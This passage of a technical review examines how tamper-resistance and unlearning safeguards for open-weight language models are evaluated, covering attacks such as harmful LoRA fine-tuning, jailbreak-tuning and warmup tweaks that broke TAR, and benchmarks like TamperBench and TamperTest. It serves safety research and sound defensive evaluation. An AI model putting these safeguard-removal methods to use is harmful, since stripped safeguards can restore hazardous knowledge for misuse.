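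To make scores comparable, a suite has to fix the attacks and their data, the procedure for finding each attack's best settings, the measures of harm and ability, and the utility floor. It also has to let people add attacks, since a defence may survive every attack in the original suite but fail against one invented later.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two of them, ELM and PB&J, have not come up so far. ELM trains the model to write about the subject as if it knew nothing about it. PB&J removes the directions in the activations that matter most for the forget set and least for other text. Che and colleagues saved eight checkpoints from each method's training and added TAR's public second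 checkpoint, for a total of 65 models.

They ran eleven attacks on each model. Five change only the prompt, for example by searching for a string of tokens that makes the model answer more questions correctly. The other six tamper with the model. Two disturb its activations, one deletes 15% of its weights, and three fine-tune it. The fine-tuning attacks use LoRA on Wikipedia text, LoRA on biology papers, and full-parameter training on biology papers.

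To choose the best checkpoint from each method, they computed an unlearning score. With $W$ for accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, $U$ for general ability, $M$ for the original model and $M'$ for the unlearned one, the score is

$$S = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - 0.25}$$

Half of $U$ comes from MT-Bench, a test of written answers, and the rest from two multiple-choice tests. A perfect method would score 1 by lowering WMDP accuracy to the level of random guessing without reducing general ability. Circuit breaking lowered WMDP accuracy by 44 points and $U$ by 1, which gives $43/45 \approx 0.96$. TAR lowered WMDP accuracy by 42 points but also lowered $U$ by 38, so it scored only 0.09.

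| Method (best checkpoint) | WMDP before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
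| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

The unlearning score says nothing about durability, since it uses only measurements made before the attack. Circuit breaking and ELM have the two best scores, and tampering brought them back to 66% and 71%. Recovery was also fast. A single gradient step on 64 examples of harmless biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. (Che and colleagues summarise their result as recovery within 16 steps, although four of the nine fine-tuning settings they list ran for 25 or 50.)

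TAR is the exception in the table, but its MT-Bench score shows that the model could hardly write. The attacks were also short, and Che and colleagues chose the settings in advance instead of tuning them for each model. Qi and colleagues needed 1,000 steps and a suitable schedule to get a TAR model above 60%. Using the same short attack on every model will make any defence that mainly slows or destabilises training look stronger than it is.

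### Can one attack stand in for another?

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could reveal a model's vulnerability to prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet, using the five prompt attacks as stand-ins. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an attack known only to the researchers affiliated with the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

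This makes fine-tuning a fairly good upper estimate of what prompts can extract, though the pattern is empirical and has exceptions. In a smaller experiment on refusals, fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs.

Predicting how much a particular prompt attack would achieve was harder. The success of pruning and of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text correlated with that of the private attack, while the stronger fine-tuning attacks were less informative. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst prompt attack, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between prediction and result only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.83. Predictions also carried over poorly to a separate biology evaluation from the Institute, where most tampering results added little to what a model's ordinary WMDP score already predicted.

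The 65 models are successive checkpoints of eight methods on one base model, so they provide less evidence than 65 independent models would. The correlations are still useful for designing a suite. The prompt attacks' success rates correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so running five of them gives little more information than running two. The tampering attacks' success rates correlated less strongly, both with one another and with those of the prompt attacks. Adding a new kind of attack to a suite is therefore more informative than adding another variant of one it already has.

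### Forty trials per attack

TamperBench, a toolkit by Hossain and colleagues, searches for the best settings for each pair of model and attack. It has nine attacks. Two fine-tune on harmless book text, one with LoRA and one with all the weights, to imitate a careless user. Three fine-tune on harmful questions and answers, one with LoRA, one with all the weights and one on a French translation. Three more, called jailbreak-tuning, add a fixed phrase or framing to the harmful examples so that the model learns to comply when a prompt contains it. The last leaves the weights unchanged and optimises extra vectors that the attacker adds to the prompt.

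For each of the fine-tuning attacks, the procedure is:

1. Choose settings from fixed ranges: a learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, a limit of 16 to 1,024 steps, a constant or cosine schedule, one of three prompt templates and, for LoRA, a rank from 8 to 64.
2. Fine-tune the model on 1,350 examples and measure its StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro scores.
3. Repeat until there are 40 trials. A search program, Optuna, uses the earlier results to pick settings that look likely to give a higher StrongREJECT score.
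4. Discard every trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score.
5. Report the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest.

If $H(c)$ and $U(c)$ are the harmfulness and ability after a trial with settings $c$, and $U_0$ is the ability before the attack, the result for model $m$ and attack $a$ is

$$S(m, a) = \max_{c \,:\, U(c) \ge 0.9\, U_0} H(c)$$

Two summary numbers follow. The worst case is the highest result over all nine attacks, and the malicious average is the mean over the set $A_{\text{mal}}$ of malicious ones:

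$$S_{\text{worst}}(m) = \max_{a} S(m, a), \qquad S_{\text{avg}}(m) = \frac{1}{|A_{\text{mal}}|} \sum_{a \in A_{\text{mal}}} S(m, a)$$

The worst case across attacks is a suitable measure when the concern is a determined attacker. The average is more useful for spotting partial progress, because a defence that stops some of the attacks can lower the average without changing the worst case.

The sweep covers eight attacks with 40 trials each on 21 models, or 6,720 runs, a much more serious search than most defences have faced. But its ranges leave out warmup and the random seed, the two changes that made attacks on TAR succeed. Optuna also maximises harmfulness without regard to the utility floor, which applies only afterwards, so it may spend many of its 40 trials on settings that ruin the model. Both gaps make the attacker look weaker than it could be. The attack through prompt vectors was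 not swept at all, because one run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run, so its mild results on the 7–8B models are weak evidence of safety.

### Every model failed

The 21 models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and include five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights released by the defences' developers. The worst case was above 0.74 for all of them. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. A form of jailbreak-tuning called competing objectives scored highest on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so the extra framing helped the attacker only slightly.

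TAR did best among the defended models, lowering the worst case from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model, so few developers would want to release it.

TAR also shows how average and worst-case scores can diverge. Since it refused 38% of requests after malicious attacks, its malicious average is at most 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the undefended model. The average therefore fell by at least 0.23, about twice the drop in the worst case. TAR stopped some attacks fairly well, but an attacker who tried all nine would have found one it didn't stop.

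Results for another defence changed between versions of the benchmark. In an earlier version, Hossain and colleagues described Triplet, a relative of circuit breaking, as often the most robust defence and the best at preserving ability. In the later version, which calls the method CRL, its average score under malicious fine-tuning is 0.85, the same as without a defence, and its worst-case score is 0.87 instead of 0.88. It helped only against harmless fine-tuning, where it lowered the average from 0.35 to 0.26. The later version used stronger attacks. For example, jailbreak-tuning originally mixed 2% harmful examples into harmless data, as someone might do to get past a company's filters, but later used only harmful examples. The stronger attacks probably explain much of the change, though the versions differ in other ways too. Scores from such a suite are therefore hard to interpret without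 knowing which version produced them.

### Seven defences rebuilt

Because released weights exist for only a few defences, Hossain and colleagues re-implemented seven methods (Booster, CRL, CTRL, RSN-Tune, TAR, T-Vaccine and SDD) and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD ended within 0.04 of the undefended malicious average. TAR lowered the malicious average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 0.4 to between 0.07 and 0.09, which is below chance, and the malicious average still reached at least 0.70.

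A re-implemented defence can fail because the method is weak or because the re-implementation is faulty. Hossain and colleagues checked most of their re-implementations against results from the original papers, with mixed success. They saw no benefit from RSN-Tune, even with its developers' own code. SDD had little effect at its published learning rate, so they used one forty times higher. The damage from CTRL also appeared when they fine-tuned on the same mix of data without CTRL's rewriting step, so the method may not be the cause. These results are a good reason to doubt the default settings of all seven defences, but a weaker reason to reject the ideas behind them.

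Several of the seven defences were designed for a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a LoRA attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the data was harmful. At 16 examples per step, the model sees up to about 20 harmful examples. They first searched for the best version of this attack on the undefended model, then ran 30 trials over the defence's settings to find those that resisted it best. They then searched for the best attack again on the resulting model. This last step is essential because a defence tuned against one fixed attack may fail when the attacker changes the learning rate.

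A tuned Booster cut the score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. A simplified TAR, which simulates one attack step instead of the original's 64, cut the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, all three models scored at least 0.82.

So Booster can work on some models when harmful examples are rare and training is short. That could help a company that screens the data customers use to fine-tune a model on its servers, or a user whose dataset contains a few bad examples. But someone who downloads the weights to misuse them has no reason to dilute the harmful data or stop after 64 steps.

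### Scoring the whole attack

TamperBench reports the model the attacker ends up with. It doesn't record how long the safeguard held, which matters if a defence is supposed to raise the cost of an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, score the whole fine-tuning run. They test the model every 100 steps up to step 500 and compute a tamper resistance integral:

$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \cdot \text{Capability}(t)\, dt$$

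Safety is 1 minus the accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying the two at each step prevents a model from getting credit for being capable at the start and safe only after it has collapsed. (Their formula omits the factor $1/T$, but the scores they report are on the scale of an average.)

In a hypothetical example, two models' capability stays at 60%. Model A scores 25% on WMDP until step 400 and then jumps to 65% at step 500. Model B jumps to 65% by step 100 and stays there. Their final scores are the same, but the TRI integral also reflects how long the jump was delayed. With straight lines joining the measurements, TRI is 0.426 for A and 0.234 for B.

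Model C scores 29% from beginning to end, and its TRI is also 0.426. An attacker can make A very knowledgeable but can do almost nothing with C. The integral still rates them equally because it averages over checkpoints that an attacker would discard. The TRI also depends on when the tester stops. If the run ended at step 400, A would look better than C, and if it continued to step 1,000 with A still at 65%, A's TRI would fall to 0.318. Reporting the curve itself avoids both problems, and a tester who has computed the integral already has the curve.

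The top two of the eleven models ranked in *TamperTest*, Phi-3-mini (0.358) and Qwen3-1.7B (0.334), have no tamper-resistant safeguard. *TamperTest* measures safety by wrong answers to biology questions, so a model can score well because it knew little biology to begin with. Dahlgren and Muhamed say that the version of Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, which scored 0.321, outperformed the undefended model, which scored 0.316. But the undefended model is Llama 3.1 rather than Llama 3, and changing the batch size from 8 to 4 moved its score by 0.022, more than four times the 0.005 difference between the two models.

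TAR came last, with a score of 0.145. Its average safety of 0.917 implies that it answered about 8% of the WMDP questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. The model was probably failing to give valid answers, which the formula counts as extra safety. TAR's low capability score outweighed that extra credit, but a more reliable definition of safety would give no credit for accuracy below chance.

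All the attacks used one learning rate, $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and each benchmark had only 100 questions. Dahlgren and Muhamed found similar rankings across four attack datasets, but Rosati and colleagues' results for TAR show that a curve can depend heavily on the learning rate. A more informative test would combine the two approaches by running a sweep, as in TamperBench, and plotting the harmfulness of the most harmful usable model the attacker could have had after each number of steps.

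### The best of forty noisy scores

Reporting the highest of many scores has a statistical cost. Suppose that all 40 trials produce equally harmful models with a true score of 0.80, and that each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. That is a realistic size for about 300 prompts if scores for single answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.35. The highest of 40 such measurements will on average be

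$$0.80 + 2.16 \times 0.02 \approx 0.843$$

where 2.16 is the expected maximum of 40 draws from a standard normal distribution. The tester would overstate the harm by about 0.04, as much as the whole range within which four of the rebuilt defences differed from no defence. The real bias is probably smaller, because every trial uses the same prompts and so shares part of its error, and because the trials differ in true harmfulness.

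Comparing a defended model with an undefended one cancels some of the bias, but not always all of it. If a defence makes 30 of the 40 trials fail the utility floor, only 10 remain, and the expected maximum falls to about 0.831. The defence would then seem to reduce harmfulness by 0.012 even if it had no effect on harmfulness itself.

If one seed happens to produce a more harmful model, the attacker can keep those weights, so the higher score is real. The score is misleading only when it is high because of luck in the measurement. The tester can separate luck in training from luck in measurement by saving the winning model and scoring it again on prompts that weren't used in the search. TamperBench reports the winning trial's score from the search itself.

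The utility floor has a similar problem. The earlier version of TamperBench measured MMLU-Pro on only 140 questions. With so few, a score near 45% has a sampling error of about eight points either way, more than the 4.5-point loss that the floor allows. Using the same questions before and after the attack removes some of this noise, but a few trials near the floor will still pass or fail by chance, so the winning trial should have to pass again on new questions.

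None of this changes the main finding, since a bias of 0.04 is too small to produce a score of 0.76 for a durable safeguard. The search can also err in the other direction by missing effective settings. If these fill 5% of the search space, 40 random draws will miss them all about 13% of the time (0.95^40). Measurement bias matters most when the differences between defences are small, and developers will want to report those small differences as progress.

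### Training for the test

Once a suite is public, developers can train against it. TAR's developers patched an early model against one attack in this way, and the final version was still vulnerable to LoRA. A developer could do the same with all nine of TamperBench's attacks, and the toolkit includes a command for tuning a defence's settings against them. Fixing known weaknesses is reasonable, but after such tuning, the score on those nine attacks is no longer good evidence of how the defence would handle an attack outside the suite.

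The UK AI Security Institute's private attack in the experiment by Che and colleagues suggests one remedy, which is to keep some attacks secret from the people who build defences. But outsiders can't check the result of a secret attack or judge whether it was fair. A suite could use public attacks for comparison and private ones as a final test, then publish the private ones when it replaces them. Adding attacks can make a model's worst-case result worse but never better, so older defences need retesting whenever the suite grows. Otherwise they could look better than newer ones only because they faced fewer attacks.

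Results from one suite also don't transfer to every kind of safeguard. TamperBench's published results concern refusals. Since StrongREJECT ignores correctness, a filtered model that confidently wrote nonsense about a virus could score as very harmful even though the filter had worked. The toolkit includes WMDP and could test whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge, but that would need different attack data and a reference model never trained on the hazardous material. Most of the models tested were small. In preliminary runs with harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, both higher than their 8B counterparts, so these runs give no evidence that size alone protects a model.

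Some work from 2026, including *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, finds that fine-tuning tests are incomplete because safeguards can also fail without any training. A suite for open-weight models therefore needs to include attacks on prompts and activations as well as fine-tuning, and its worst-case result should be taken across all of them.

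## What a durability claim should report

Most of the reporting rules proposed for durability tests come from research on adversarial examples, which had the same problem some years earlier. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* after other researchers had quickly broken most of that field's published defences. They included a rule only if they knew of several flawed evaluations it would have exposed.

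Qi and colleagues ask anyone who claims a safeguard is durable to state a threat model (what the attacker wants, knows and can do), test with attacks adapted to the defence, and use several seeds and several measures. Zloczower and colleagues ask testers to report results throughout the attack, the model's general ability, and the results of the same attack on an undefended model. Each of these rules would have exposed a problem in a published test.

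| Rule | Proposed by | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| State the threat model | Carlini and colleagues, Qi and colleagues | TAR's headline claim covered 28 attacks, including the LoRA attacks that broke it |
| Adapt the attack to the defence | Carlini and colleagues, Qi and colleagues | A longer warmup removed the loss spike that had protected TAR |
| Use several seeds | Qi and colleagues | Two attacks on TAR with no reported recovery passed 60% in the best of five runs |
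| Use several measures | Qi and colleagues | TAR's first checkpoint scored about 25% by likeliest letter but over 45% on written answers |
| Report results as the attack continues | Zloczower and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues | TAR stood at 36% after the short attacks of Che and colleagues but passed 60% after 1,000 steps |
| Measure ability as well as harm | Zloczower and colleagues | The most harmful attacked version of Qwen3-8B had lost most of its general ability |
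| Attack an undefended version too | Zloczower and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues | *TamperTest* compared a defended Llama 3 with an undefended Llama 3.1 |

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own checklist mindlessly, because a useless defence could pass every check and some of the strongest defences they knew of did not pass them all.

### Has the attack run its course?

One item on the 2019 checklist is to verify that doubling the number of iterations doesn't make the attack more successful. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked a defended image classifier whose developers had reported 48.4% accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 iterations and to 10% with 250. More iterations made no further difference, so the 250-iteration attack passed the check.

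But the defence was even weaker than that result suggested. Repeating the attack three times on each image reduced accuracy to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original, reduced it to 0%. The doubling check can show that one attack has reached its limit, but a developer still needs to try others.

The doubling check needs adjusting for fine-tuning. An attacker on an image classifier may change each pixel only up to a fixed amount, so extra iterations search the same limited space and the results eventually level off. Fine-tuning usually has no such limit. More steps can move the weights further, and more hazardous text can teach the model more facts. A model that never learned biology would fail a strict doubling check if the attacker kept supplying new biology papers, but the failure wouldn't show that the model had hidden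 knowledge.

When a safeguard relies on the model not knowing something, a fine-tuning test is more informative if the fine-tuning data doesn't contain the answers, as in EleutherAI's fine-tuning on WikiText. If the data does contain them, the tester needs to compare the results with those of a model that was never trained on that knowledge.

In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues also ask testers to plot success against the attacker's budget and to extend the plot until the attack succeeds completely. In a durability test, the natural end point is where the defended model reaches the undefended model's score. The developer can then report how many steps each model took to reach a given score. If the defended model never matches the undefended one, the developer can report where the test stopped.

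Testers need separate fine-tuning runs at several lengths, each with its own learning-rate schedule. Saving checkpoints from one long run isn't quite enough, because the early ones fall within a warmup set for the full run, while someone planning a 100-step attack would use a schedule made for 100 steps.

### Twenty-eight attacks, one average

TAR's original average covered 28 attacks. Twenty used the same basic fine-tuning approach on one biology dataset, with different learning rates, optimisers, schedules, batch sizes and sets of trainable weights. The other eight used three other datasets. Only two of the 28 used LoRA.

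Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model at 25% on WMDP and two bring it to 60%. The mean is

$$\frac{26 \times 25\% + 2 \times 60\%}{28} = 27.5\%$$

The worst of the 28 results is still 60%.

A developer can lower the mean further, without improving the defence, by adding variants of the failed attack. Adding 28 more brings the mean down to about 26.3%, while the worst case stays at 60%. Carlini and colleagues warned that running many nearly identical attacks adds little. If the two successful attacks are the only ones that use LoRA, averaging within each method first gives 25% for full-parameter fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. The mean of those two figures is 42.5%. The model is the same, but this mean is higher because the two methods now have equal weight.

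An average is still the right summary for accidental damage by ordinary users, provided its weights reflect what those users do. Only two of the 28 attacks use LoRA, so weighting all attacks equally gives it a weight of 7%, which is probably far too low for a method whose main attraction is that it needs fewer computing resources. Qi and colleagues recommend that any average account for clusters of similar attacks, and that the worst case get more emphasis when the concern is security.

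Even the worst single attack can understate the danger. Carlini and colleagues count an image as broken if any attack breaks it. Similarly, an attacker trying to get past refusals could keep several attacked models and put each question to all of them. If two models each answer a different half of the harmful prompts, each complies with 50%, but together they answer all of them. This approach is less suited to knowledge tests, because an attacker who gets two different answers may not know which is right.

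### Rating a model like a safe

Qi and colleagues offer the TL-15 rating for safes as a model. That rating assumes an expert works on the safe for 15 minutes, whereas a durability test often uses default settings that the tester never tuned to the defence.

A threat model also makes a claim testable. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, either no experiment can refute the claim or almost any can. An attack outside the threat model's limits may show that a defence has little practical use, but it doesn't refute the developer's claim.

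Three of TAR's published full-parameter attacks, the ones that Qi and colleagues later repeated with new seeds, would support a claim much narrower than the original one of resistance to 5,000 steps:

1. Tools: full-parameter fine-tuning with AdamW on the biology forget set. The claim excludes LoRA, which largely breaks the safeguard.
2. Attack budget: 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, with one run of each of three configurations (batch size 32 or 64, with or without a 30-step warmup at the larger size).
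3. Measure: accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, read from the likeliest letter, without a chat template.
4. Threshold: the safeguard counts as broken if any run reaches 50%. The highest published result was about 45%.
5. Utility floor: none. A model that reaches 50% counts as broken however much other ability it has lost.

The developer should also report how much the defence reduced the model's general ability, since the five parts describe only what happens under attack. Carlini and colleagues likewise ask for a model's accuracy when it is not under attack.

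Written this way, the claim is much less impressive, and a reader can see its weak points. The most obvious is the limit of "one run". The claim would be false if the budget allowed five seeds per configuration, the number Qi and colleagues used. The later measurements by Rosati and colleagues support only a claim about a short delay.

Fifteen minutes of resistance can be enough for a safe because an alarm may bring someone to interrupt the burglar, but nobody interrupts a person who is fine-tuning a downloaded model. A developer therefore has to explain why an attacker would stop at the stated budget. A limit of 500 documents could be justified if suitable documents are hard to get, but a limit of 500 steps usually isn't, because running more steps takes little extra compute.

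These distinctions also matter for policy. Qi and colleagues cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2024 draft guidance on misuse risk as an example of policymakers beginning to suggest durable safeguards to manage the risks of open-weight models. An official who reads "resists 5,000 steps" could easily take it as a general property of the model, even though it covers only the attacks its developers tried.

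### Current practice

Casper and colleagues found that developers claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, while outside tests found resistance to only several hundred. Hossain and colleagues cite this gap as one reason for building TamperBench. The gap can arise even if developers are honest, because they choose their attacks while building the defence, whereas an outsider studies the finished defence and has a strong incentive to keep trying after an attack fails. A step count from a developer's own test should therefore carry less weight than the same count from an outside test.

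Testing can be uneven within a single paper. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) propose *BLADE*, an unlearning method that trains a model to be uncertain about the forget set while repeatedly repairing its performance on the retain set. They report most of their main results over five seeds and made 120 runs to check how sensitive the method is to its settings. But for the relearning attack, they fine-tuned on the forget set for only one epoch, at one learning rate and with one seed. They explain that they limited the scale of this test because their evaluation toolkit supports adversarial tests only on TOFU.

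The attack still lowered BLADE's composite score, which combines forgetting with general usefulness, by 69% on average across two model sizes and three forget sets. It lowered the score of PDU, a competing method, by 61%. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge the weakness in their limitations section, but in the abstract they mention only stability under larger forget sets and repeated unlearning. Someone who reads only the abstract could therefore misunderstand what "robustness" means here.

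This limited test is enough to show that BLADE fails, but it would have been weak evidence of durability if BLADE had survived. It also can't show that PDU is more durable, because the gap between 69% and 61% could depend on the seed or the learning rate.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues do not run the attack on a model that never saw the forget set. The attacker trains on the same answers that the test looks for, in forget sets of 40 to 400 questions, so some of the measured loss of forgetting must be new learning. TOFU includes models trained without the forget set, which the paper uses as a reference before the attack. Running the same attack on those models would have shown how much of the loss to attribute to unlearning.

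### Objections to stricter rules

Small research groups may not be able to afford forty trials of every attack. For small models this is less of a problem than it sounds. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues put their total compute at about 450 GPU-hours, leaving out failed attempts and parameter sweeps. Ten epochs of gradient ascent on the largest forget set took 1.1 minutes with the smaller model and 3.3 minutes with the larger one, and ten epochs of relearning should take about as long. Forty trials on both models and all three forget sets would then need at most

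$$40 \times 3 \times (1.1 + 3.3) = 528 \text{ minutes}$$

or about nine GPU-hours of training for each unlearning method. Sweeping both BLADE and PDU would add roughly 4% to the total, plus the time to score the models.

The objection is stronger for large models. When Hossain and colleagues tested models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, they reduced the search to 30 trials and ran only one or two attacks on each model. A group without the compute for a full search can still make a smaller claim and release the defended model so that others can continue testing it. Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing models partly because some researchers lack the compute to train their own. Rebuilding a defence also takes time. In an earlier review of published defences, some members of the Carlini team spent five times as long re-implementing the defences as attacking them.

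Releasing models and attacks may also help people who want to misuse them, as Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge about their own work. They used public data and standard fine-tuning, reported total scores without printing harmful answers, and released neither the defended nor the attacked models. Withholding the attacked models is sensible, but the case for withholding the defended ones is weaker, because anyone can already download the undefended originals, and outsiders have to rebuild all six defences on four models to check the results.

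The risk of publishing an attack depends on what it involves. Disclosing a longer warmup probably adds little risk, since a determined attacker would likely think of it anyway, but a dataset that restores missing weapons knowledge could give an attacker something that is otherwise hard to obtain. Testers can publish training settings and scores while keeping such data and the restored model's weights private.

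Security researchers often report a software flaw to the developer first so that it can send out a patch. This helps less with a model people have already downloaded, because the developer can't repair those copies, but early warning can still help with the next release.

The third objection is that a worst-case rule would reject defences that make successful attacks harder to find without stopping the best one. Suppose that 30 of 40 trials succeed against an undefended model and only two of 40 against a defended one, but the best attack on each reaches the same score. The worst case is then identical, yet an attacker picking settings at random would need on average about 1.3 tries for the first model and 20 for the second. At 37 minutes a run, those tries would take about 49 minutes and 12 hours respectively.

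A developer can report this gain without weakening the worst-case rule by publishing the results of all 40 trials, which requires no further experiments once the search is done. The developer could then claim that the defence increases the computing time needed for a first successful attack from under an hour to half a day. That claim wouldn't apply to later attackers if the first one shares the settings that worked.
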